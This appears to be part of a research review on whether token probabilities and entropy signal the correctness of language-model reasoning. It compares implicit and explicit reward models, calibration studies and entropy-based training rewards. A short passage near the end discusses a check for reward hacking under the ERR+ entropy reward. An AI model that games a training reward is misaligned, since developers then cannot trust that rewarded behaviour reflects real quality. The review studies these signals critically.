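Comparing two kinds of reward model helps show what is lost when token probabilities are used to measure quality. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. The explicit kind computes a score by applying a small linear layer to the model's internal representation of the response. The implicit kind uses the log of the response's probability, relative to a reference model, as its score.

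In a controlled experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both explicit and implicit models learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, while the implicit models did so in only about 2% of cases, effectively reversing the preference.

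When training an implicit model raises the probability of the exact tokens in a preferred response, it can lower the probability of other tokens that fit the same place, including those of a paraphrase. An explicit model instead receives its training signal through the internal representation, where responses with similar meanings tend to lie close together. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on responses absent from its training data, however long it trains.

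The pattern was less extreme with realistic data. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat preferences, explicit reward models reached 75.2% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, and implicit ones reached 64.6%. On paraphrased and translated responses, explicit models scored 66.5% and implicit ones 60.2%. When the researchers trained on mathematics and tested on differently worded mathematics, explicit models scored 98.8% and implicit ones 51.5%. Removing the reference model from the implicit score did not eliminate the difference, which is relevant because the endogenous reward also has no reference model.

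These models were trained on preference pairs, so the results do not directly measure what a pretrained model's logits contain. But they do show that a model can represent a distinction internally without reflecting it in the probabilities it assigns to particular wordings. That is a reason to look for signals of correctness in a model's activations as well as in its output.

### The case for the endogenous reward

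Defenders can concede most of these points and keep a narrower claim. Ranking finished responses to one question doesn't require state values, because the undetermined levels cancel. The argument also works with imperfect authors, as long as correct responses tend to be more probable than incorrect ones of similar length among texts of the kind the prompt calls for. This has to be measured, and the answer may differ between chat and competition mathematics.

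The prompt also gives some control over whose standards the logits reflect. Li and colleagues gave the model a separate instruction for each of four domains and tested each version on preference data from all four. The version with the matching instruction best predicted the preferences in every domain. The academic version reached 76.9% on academic preferences but only 52.6% on entertainment, where the entertainment version reached 72.1%. A prompt that asks for expert work might similarly shift the comparison towards what experts write.

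Some of Razin and colleagues' results also favour implicit rewards. After training on chat data, implicit models outperformed explicit ones on mathematics and code, 72.0% to 62.1%. In another experiment, an implicit reward model was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate a single valid one. Token probabilities can therefore be used to reliably distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones even when the model would almost never produce a valid one, at least after training on labelled pairs.

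*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the proof that logits are soft Q-values, but describes the resulting endogenous reward as blind to structural logic because it measures statistical likelihood. The method samples 64 solutions to each question, keeps those whose final answer passes a check, and combines the model's logits along them into a consensus distribution. It then adds a term to the endogenous reward that penalises departures from this consensus. The state values cancel in the combined formula, leaving the token's log-probability plus the change in distance from the consensus.

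Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger than those Li and colleagues used, scored 46.2% on MATH before training, 53.9% after training with the plain endogenous reward and 65.2% with the new method. On the hardest problems, it scored 38.5%, 44.1% and 58.1%. The plain reward thus clearly improved accuracy in a larger model tested by a different group.

The answer check adds outside information about which solutions are right, so the further 11-point gain on MATH cannot be attributed to the logits alone. Chen and colleagues also state that the term they add to the plain reward does not change the optimal policy. If so, the extra accuracy probably comes from training on the filtered solutions or from easier optimization.

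## How well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers

The narrower claim for the endogenous reward was that correct responses tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Researchers test it by scoring a model's responses and checking against an answer key whether the scores correlate with correctness. The studies below do not train the model on these scores. Their results range from near chance to almost perfect, partly because the studies address two different questions.

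Confidence could separate correct from incorrect answers in two ways. It may be higher on problems the model usually solves than on problems it usually fails, and it may be higher for the correct responses to a single problem than for the incorrect ones. A developer who wants to spend more computing time on hard problems needs the first kind of separation, while choosing an answer, or rewarding one response over another in training, depends on the second.

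### Easy problems and right answers

In this invented example, a model answers three problems four times each.

| Problem | Confidence of correct responses | Confidence of incorrect responses | Mean confidence | AUROC within the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

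Mean confidence ranks the problems correctly by difficulty, but within each problem, confidence separates correct from incorrect responses no better than chance. Pooling all twelve responses gives an AUROC of 0.72, which makes confidence look like a moderately good test of correctness.

Most published figures are pooled in this way. Many studies collect one response per question, so they can only compare a correct answer to one question with an incorrect answer to another. Sampling more responses per question hardly changes this if the pool contains many questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 99% of correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions. Their logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.58 among pairs from the same question.

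Semantic entropy has a single value for each question, so it can only make between-problem comparisons.

### Calibration before reasoning models

The best-known early evidence is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They gave base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. Lettered options suit token probabilities because a single token gives the whole answer, so the probabilities don't reflect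 uncertainty about wording.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested confidence scores on free-form answers. The mean log-probability of a greedy response was higher on trivia questions that the 52-billion-parameter model got right than on those it got wrong, though the two distributions overlapped. They used the mean rather than the sum because harder programming problems need longer answers, so length would have confounded the sum. They also estimated trajectory entropy from 200 samples per question. On programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor as models grew, because larger models wrote a wider variety of correct programs. They concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer.

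Post-training can worsen calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues tested a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, it was badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations, which suggests that the tuning had mostly exaggerated the differences in probability between options. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also showed worse calibration after post-training, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described the effect as an established finding. The loss is not always severe. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

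Semantic entropy extended the measurement to free-text answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence did, in both question answering and longer texts.

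### Why pretraining can produce calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for calibration in base models. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Suppose this share is 70% on a set of questions, but the largest group is correct on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of the model's most common answer on those questions would reduce its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss.

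They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn, which is the case only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when a mathematics problem takes a page of working to solve. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it from models that write a reasoning trace or have been through reinforcement learning.

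More than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters fitted this pattern. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, they were well calibrated on nearly all tasks, including mathematics, and small models did about as well as large ones. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they were underconfident on mathematics. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Of three related Mistral-7B models, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation.

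### Measurements on reasoning tasks

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two questions. They tested five recent models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and applied every score to the same responses. For the between-problem comparison, they used the concordance index, which is the probability that when a model answers one question correctly more often than another, its mean confidence is also higher on that question. A value of 0.5 is chance, as with AUROC.

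| Model | Logit gap, within problems | Logit gap, between problems | Token entropy, within problems | Token entropy, between problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

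Low mean entropy was a reasonable sign of an easy problem, but on four of the five models it did not help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. The logit gap did better, but it ranked the correct response above the incorrect one only about six times in ten. Self-certainty, computed over the 20 most likely tokens, performed almost exactly like the logit gap, and the log-probability of the top token performed like entropy. The difference probably comes from the less likely tokens, which barely affect entropy. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer raised the logit gap's average within-problem AUROC to 0.63.

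Some of the between-problem advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the logit gap's between-problem score fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The remaining advantage over the within-problem score was too small to distinguish from chance.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, also compared responses to the same question, sampling five and keeping the one with the lowest entropy. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, the kept responses would be as accurate as the average of all five. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, they were more accurate than that average in three cases, equally accurate in three and less accurate in six. The best result was a rise from 40% to 48% on AIME 2025 for a 7-billion-parameter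 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 67% to 60%.

### Stated confidence, agreement and length

A model can also state its confidence in words, or choose between "True" and "False" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the second method, called P(True), which uses the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the score.

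A model's stated confidence often fails to separate correct from incorrect answers because it hardly varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the highest confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for its output entropy.

Agreement among sampled answers usually separates correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence or perplexity does. On GSM8K, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for stated confidence, 0.69 for perplexity and 0.89 for agreement. These results compare answers across different problems rather than several answers to the same problem.

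The advantage of agreement is less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence did best when the scores were used to choose which questions to leave unanswered. On AIME problems, where the model was rarely right, every signal was weak, and the model gave a readable statement of confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

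Response length would be a useful baseline for all these scores. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so token count alone might separate easy problems from hard ones. An AUROC for length on the same responses would show how much the probabilities add, but studies of confidence seldom report one.

### Early stopping in *Think Just Enough*

*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) uses the between-problem signal to save computing time. The model works on a question in up to four steps of 8,192 tokens each, refining its answer at each step. After the first step, the procedure computes the mean token entropy from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to one. The model returns its answer if the mean is below a threshold and otherwise continues.

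The main threshold is the mean entropy of correct first-step responses. Sharma and Chopra estimate that five to ten examples are enough to set it, but they found no value that worked across models and benchmarks. They also derive three more elaborate thresholds, which account for the gap between the entropies of correct and incorrect responses.

The models tested were two open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS 120B and 20B) and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The table gives entropies in bits. Cohen's d is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread within each group, and a value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

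| Model | Benchmark | Entropy when correct | Entropy when incorrect | Cohen's d | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2024 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 1.72 | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2025 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 26.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.56 | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME 2025 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 40% |
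| GPT-OSS 20B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2025 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.82 | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 50.5% |

Correct responses had lower entropy in all nine cases. If the entropies of correct and incorrect responses followed bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 0.72 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69, and a d of 1.95 to about 0.92. The AIME figures are imprecise because each competition has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS 120B got 86% of the 2024 problems right in the first step, so its d of 1.72 depends on about four wrong answers. The value of 1.89 for GPT-OSS 20B looks too high, since Sharma and Chopra's reported means and spreads imply about 1.3.

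The paper reports savings of 25–50% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. However, every AIME saving in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that the figures measure the share of the 30 questions stopped early rather than the share of tokens saved. A stopped question still uses the first of its four steps, so if all steps had the same length, stopping 40% of questions would save 30% of the tokens. The paper's separate comparison of thresholds on AIME 2024 is also inconsistent with some of the reported results. It gives a saving of 24% for Qwen3-30B under the same rule, and a two-point loss of accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B.

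The method is still sensible, because deciding when to stop only requires finding problems that the model has probably already solved, not choosing between two answers to the same problem. GPT-OSS 20B's entropy separated solved from unsolved problems well in this experiment, but Zhou and colleagues found that it was almost at chance in separating correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

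### Whether pretraining is enough

Sharma and Chopra also ran Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on GPQA-Diamond. Its mean entropy was 0.242 for correct answers and 0.255 for incorrect ones, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the link between entropy and correctness comes from advanced post-training, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, and is absent from standard instruction-tuned and pretrained models.

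If this were right, it would count against the idea that next-token training alone gives the logits information about the value of a line of reasoning. But the experiment included no base model. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has also been post-trained, and its pretraining differs from that of the other three models. Results from one model on one benchmark cannot show which difference matters. A better test would compare the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of a single model on the same questions.

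Other evidence contradicts the claim about pretrained models, at least for short answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that mean log-probability carried some information about correctness in base models, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The case is weaker for long reasoning traces, where even base models were poorly calibrated, although poorly calibrated confidence can still separate correct from incorrect answers.

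The two sets of findings are compatible because post-training can distort the scale of a model's probabilities and still improve how well they rank problems by difficulty. Pretraining seems to produce some link between confidence and correctness, but these studies do not show that it lets confidence rank long solutions to the same problem by correctness, which a training reward would need to do.

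### Confident errors

If most of the training text on a subject repeats a misconception, a model that predicts that text well will give the misconception a high probability. It will then state the misconception with low entropy and repeat it in nearly every sample, so neither token probabilities nor agreement between samples will reveal the error. Memorised patterns have a similar effect. When a problem differs from a well-known puzzle in only one condition, the familiar solution may remain the most predictable continuation even though it is wrong.

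*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the mean log-probabilities of right and wrong answers differed by only about 0.05 nats, equivalent to a 5% difference in the typical probability of a token. Many wrong answers were among the most confident.

Reasoning traces can also make a model overconfident in its final answer. Once the trace has reached "so the total is 42", the final answer only repeats that number, and the model gives it a probability close to 1 whether or not it is right. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* using the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the answer tokens of Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, the error was 0.042 on GSM8K, with 95.8% accuracy, and 0.190 on GSMHard, which puts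 larger numbers into similar problems, with 81.0% accuracy. In both cases the error equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have given its answer tokens a probability of almost 1 throughout.

Averaging probabilities over the whole response reduced the calibration error for all five models on all three data sets. In Ma and colleagues' plots for Llama 3.1 8B, the curves for correct and incorrect responses start together and gradually separate as the responses continue, so the useful signal builds up from many small differences. But whole-response confidence did not fall enough on harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, and the calibration error of its average token probability rose from 0.05 to 0.46.

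Ma and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy, and 50 examples were often enough to improve calibration greatly. For the answer tokens of Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, the error dropped from 0.62 to 0.06. The curve corrects confidence on average but adds no information beyond the original score. The curves also transferred badly between datasets and models. One fitted on GSMHard worsened the same model's calibration on GSM8K, as did one fitted to another model's answers on GSM8K.

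Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can expose some confident errors, because the other models may not share the mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined the disagreement among a model's own answers with the disagreement between its answers and those of other models. On the ambiguous questions of AmbigQA, this raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.65 to 0.75. The gains for three other models were smaller, and the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. This check will probably also miss misconceptions that are widespread in training text, since different models learn from much of the same text.

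### Uncertainty about wording

The opposite error, high entropy when the answer is not in doubt, occurs because a solution can be worded in many ways. In Zhou and colleagues' data, tokens containing ordinary words had an average entropy of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.05 for tokens containing digits. Word-like tokens made up about 42% of the text, so they account for well over half of the entropy in a typical response. Mean entropy over all tokens therefore largely measures how freely the model could have phrased its solution.

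This influence is hard to remove. Zhou and colleagues tried giving words, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation equal weight, regardless of their share of the text. The within-problem AUROC of the logit gap rose for four of the five models, but by only 0.01 to 0.02. Dropping the later pieces of long words, which are nearly always predictable, did not help consistently. Filtering by token type also removes useful signal along with the noise, because some word choices matter. For example, "however" can introduce a correction and "therefore" a conclusion.

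Semantic entropy and answer agreement avoid this problem, but not the one in Kadavath and colleagues' programming results, where capable models wrote many genuinely different correct solutions.

### Which models researchers have tested

GPT-OSS 120B, which Sharma and Chopra tested, is the largest model in these studies whose token entropy was measured on reasoning tasks. The newest are the Gemma 4 models, which Zhou and colleagues tested in 2026. All of them have open weights, so anyone who runs them can read the full next-token distribution.

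Ma and colleagues excluded closed models because outsiders can use only the data that developers choose to release. But OpenAI's interface supplied token probabilities for gpt-4.1-mini, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used to compute P(True). P(True) requires only the probabilities of two tokens after the answer, whereas mean entropy and self-certainty require a probability distribution at every step of the reasoning trace.

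Methods that use only text remain available for any model whose output is visible. Agreement requires only repeated answers. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses the reasoning trace, comparing how often the model hedges with how often it checks its work. Its AUROC was 0.77 on Qwen3-4B and 0.84 on GPT-OSS 120B. If a developer hides the reasoning trace, outsiders can't use this method either and are left with agreement and stated confidence.

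## Where in a reasoning trace the entropy lies and what it marks

Zhou and colleagues found that mean token entropy barely distinguished correct from incorrect responses to the same problem on four of the five models they tested. One possible reason is that a mean ignores where the uncertainty occurs. Two traces of 1,000 tokens could each have 100 tokens at 2 nats and the rest at zero, which gives both a mean of 0.2 nats. If the uncertain tokens all come early in one trace, while the model is choosing a method, but continue to the last line in the other, the model settles on a solution only in the first.

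### A few tokens carry nearly all the entropy

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens by entropy. Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models generated the tokens while working on seven sets of mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek made these models by fine-tuning Qwen models on traces from its reasoning model R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

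*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats and 20% were above 0.672 nats, so the tokens below 0.01 supplied less than 4% of the total entropy.

The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectors, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. Guan and colleagues also found mainly transition words among the largest contributors, though their chart shows only complete English words, not symbols or word fragments.

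Guan and colleagues conclude that mean entropy works as a "soft count" of transition words. A trace can therefore get a higher mean just because the model writes "but" and "wait" more often, and a reward for low mean entropy discourages those words. The count is also imprecise, because a connector can have high entropy whether the model's probability is split between two methods or only between "so" and "thus".

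### Forking tokens

Wang and colleagues call the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", because different choices there can lead to different lines of reasoning. To test this idea, they sampled tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats at one temperature and the rest at another. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it moderately for forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it for the others could turn the output into nonsense.

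The damage elsewhere is unsurprising, since usually only one token fits in the middle of a word or a formula. But the model also did worse when a low temperature at the forks made it nearly always choose the most probable token, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low entropy is good in itself.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 base models by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 than it did when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 5 points higher on each, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with either method. Training only on the other 80% of tokens led to a marked decline in performance. Using the top 10% or 50% of tokens worked less well than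 using the top 20%.

Part of this result follows from how the update works. It changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.999 hardly changes the model, whatever its role in the reasoning. That explains why the low-entropy tokens contribute little, but not why leaving them out helped the larger models. Training also used an answer key to determine which choices at the forks to reinforce, so the experiment shows where feedback about correctness changes a model, but not that a trace with more forks is better reasoned.

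### Exploration or confusion

Entropy can be high because several continuations are useful, or because the model has no good basis for choosing one. It can be low because the model has resolved a question, or because it has committed to an answer too early.

In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues argue that high entropy marks useful exploration. In Qwen2.5 base models' responses to mathematics problems, logical connectors had a higher average entropy than other tokens. So did sentences in which the model checked its work, which the researchers found by searching for words like "verify". They also compared each new sentence generated during reinforcement learning with the base model's outputs. The 10% that differed most in meaning, which they labelled rare, had a higher average entropy too.

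None of these correlations shows that the checking or the novelty helped. Cheng and colleagues' training experiment comes closer. They added a bonus to each token's advantage A:

ψ = min(αH, |A| / 2)

H is the token's entropy, and α is 0.4 with GRPO and 0.1 with PPO, a related method that learns to estimate values instead of comparing responses within a group. The bonus is limited to |A| / 2 so that it never turns a penalty into a reward. It reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in correct responses and reduces the penalty on them in incorrect ones.

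With PPO, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 7.9% to 11.7% and its pass@256 from 43.3% to 56.7%. The gains were smaller with GRPO, where pass@1 rose from 10.7% to 11.8% and pass@256 from 50.0% to 53.3%. Llama-3.2-3B improved on some benchmarks, but with GRPO its pass@128 on the AMC 2023 competition fell by 4.8 points. The results support paying attention to uncertain choices, but they don't support rewarding uncertainty by itself, because a verifier still determined which responses were correct.

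Guan and colleagues treat a burst of entropy as a sign that the model is stuck. In one of their examples, a model finds the right answer to a geometry problem, makes a small slip while checking it, and then starts one new attempt after another with "wait" and "but". Their method divides the mean entropy of the latest 512 tokens by the mean over the whole trace so far. If the ratio exceeds 2, it ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

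This raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the seven benchmarks from 67.6% to 75.5% and reduced token use by 8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gained less, from 87.3% to 89.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model fell from 32.3% to 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the gain may come from traces that would otherwise have reached the token limit without giving an answer.

The two findings are compatible because Guan and colleagues compare each trace's uncertainty with its own earlier level. An amount of uncertainty that is normal on one problem can be a sign of trouble on another. When they used a fixed threshold instead, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder mathematics benchmarks dropped from 61.0% to 57.7%.

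### What "wait" contributes

*Oops, Wait* (2026) shows that the word "wait" can mark different things depending on where it appears in a trace. In many traces, the probability of the answer jumps at some point. Before the jump, "wait" usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case", while after the jump it usually introduces a second look at an answer the model has already reached.

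Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested whether such expressions of doubt help models reason. They blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "hmm", while two distilled R1 models solved problems. Accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written themselves under an instruction not to express doubt. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 dropped from 80.0% to 43.3%. A reward that removes hesitation could therefore remove some of a model's ability to recover from mistakes.

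They also tried adding doubt to failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models. They cut the solutions off at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. Around 15% then reached a correct answer. At the latest cut, 90% of the way through, almost none did so without the phrase.

These experiments are better evidence than correlations because the researchers changed the text and measured the effect. But they inserted doubt only into solutions they already knew were wrong, and the same phrase might spoil some correct ones. Although doubt can be useful, it is a poor sign that something has gone wrong. When reasoning models questioned a step without any visible error, the solution was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average, according to GPT-5 as a judge.

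Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional expressions of doubt eventually bring the model's uncertainty about the answer to zero. However, they assume that each expression of doubt reduces the uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, which is most of what they needed to prove. The result also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be certain and wrong.

In their study of failures, Kim and colleagues found that base models often left the correct path without any explicit contradiction, so that each step still followed plausibly from the one before. They did not measure entropy in these traces, but such text could easily have low entropy all the way to a wrong answer.

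### Rewarding drops in entropy

If both high and low entropy are ambiguous, the change from one to the other might be more informative. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward a model for moving from uncertain tokens to certain ones. Their score adds up the drops between neighbouring tokens in the reasoning trace:

ERR = Σₜ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1)

T is the number of tokens in the trace. A correct response earns 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to 1.5. An incorrect one earns 0.1 regardless of its entropy. A second training phase favours short responses.

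The main comparison is with PEAR, which penalises mean entropy during reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PEAR | ERR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3 | 81.8 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 84.0 |

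Penalising mean entropy lowered accuracy most on hard problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to 33.3% with PEAR but rose to 60.0% with ERR+. The 68.4% for the smallest model is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%.

Entropy drops probably did not cause the improvement. Over a whole trace, the total of the drops nearly equals the total of the rises. The difference is the entropy of the first token minus that of the last, which cannot exceed about 12 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The score therefore measures how much entropy fluctuates, and a model that is still uncertain at the end can score as highly as one that reaches a firm conclusion.

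The same arithmetic weakens one of Jiang and colleagues' checks for reward hacking. The ratio of entropy rises to drops stayed near 1 during training, but it would do so in any long trace. They also report that entropy changed direction fewer times, which is more informative, though the traces also became shorter.

The cap on the reward is another problem. In a trace of 1,612 tokens, the average length on GSM8K after the first phase, the bonus reaches its maximum once the drops total about 12 nats, but Jiang and colleagues report a total of about 281. With these settings, nearly every correct response would earn the same 1.5, so the bonus could not distinguish between them. When they instead divided the score by T rather than its logarithm, which would keep the bonus well below the cap, average accuracy was only 48.6%.

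Jiang and colleagues based their method on the observation that running mean entropy declined more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. But they pooled traces from all the AIME 2024 problems, so the gap may reflect differences in problem difficulty. They show a within-problem comparison for only one pair of traces.

### Uncertainty about the answer itself

Much of the entropy in a trace concerns wording, so Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, measured uncertainty on the answer tokens alone. After each reasoning step, Guo appended the true answer to the text so far and averaged the entropy over its tokens:

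H(Y | Cₖ) = (1/|Y|) Σₜ H(p(· | Cₖ, y₍<t₎))

Y is the true answer, |Y| is the number of tokens in it, y₍<t₎ are the answer tokens before position t, and Cₖ is the problem plus the first k steps. The contribution of step k is the fall in this entropy, H(Y | Cₖ₋₁) − H(Y | Cₖ).

Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o wrote solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, and a separate model, Qwen3-8B, supplied the probabilities used to measure uncertainty. Uncertainty fell steadily in correct solutions. In incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in subjects where the models were less accurate; in subjects where they were more accurate, it fell but remained higher than in correct solutions.

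Guo reports these results only as average curves, without an AUROC or a comparison with the mean entropy of the trace. The curves for correct and incorrect solutions also cover different problems, so difficulty could again explain the gap. Incorrect solutions were longer on average, which is consistent with their problems being harder.

The curves are harder to interpret because Guo also found that the probability of the true answer did not consistently separate correct from incorrect solutions and was often higher in the incorrect ones. If falling entropy meant the model was closing in on the right answer, this probability should have risen as entropy fell. One possible explanation is that the formula places the answer directly after an unfinished solution, so entropy at the first answer token partly measures what kind of text the model expects next.

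The method needs the true answer, so it can be used for research, but a user could not run it on a new problem. Guo suggests discarding solutions whose uncertainty doesn't fall, but the study did not test this.

### Evenness across steps

Gwak and colleagues made the comparison that controls for difficulty, choosing among five responses to the same question. They started from a hypothesis in linguistics that speakers spread information evenly so as not to overload the listener. They split each trace into steps at blank lines, took the mean token entropy uᵢ of each step, and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1:

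ũᵢ = (uᵢ − min u) / (max u − min u)

One score is the variance of these values over the whole trace. The other counts sudden jumps, where the change from one step to the next, Δᵢ = ũᵢ − ũᵢ₋₁, is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. The rescaling removes the overall entropy level, so both scores depend only on the shape of the curve.

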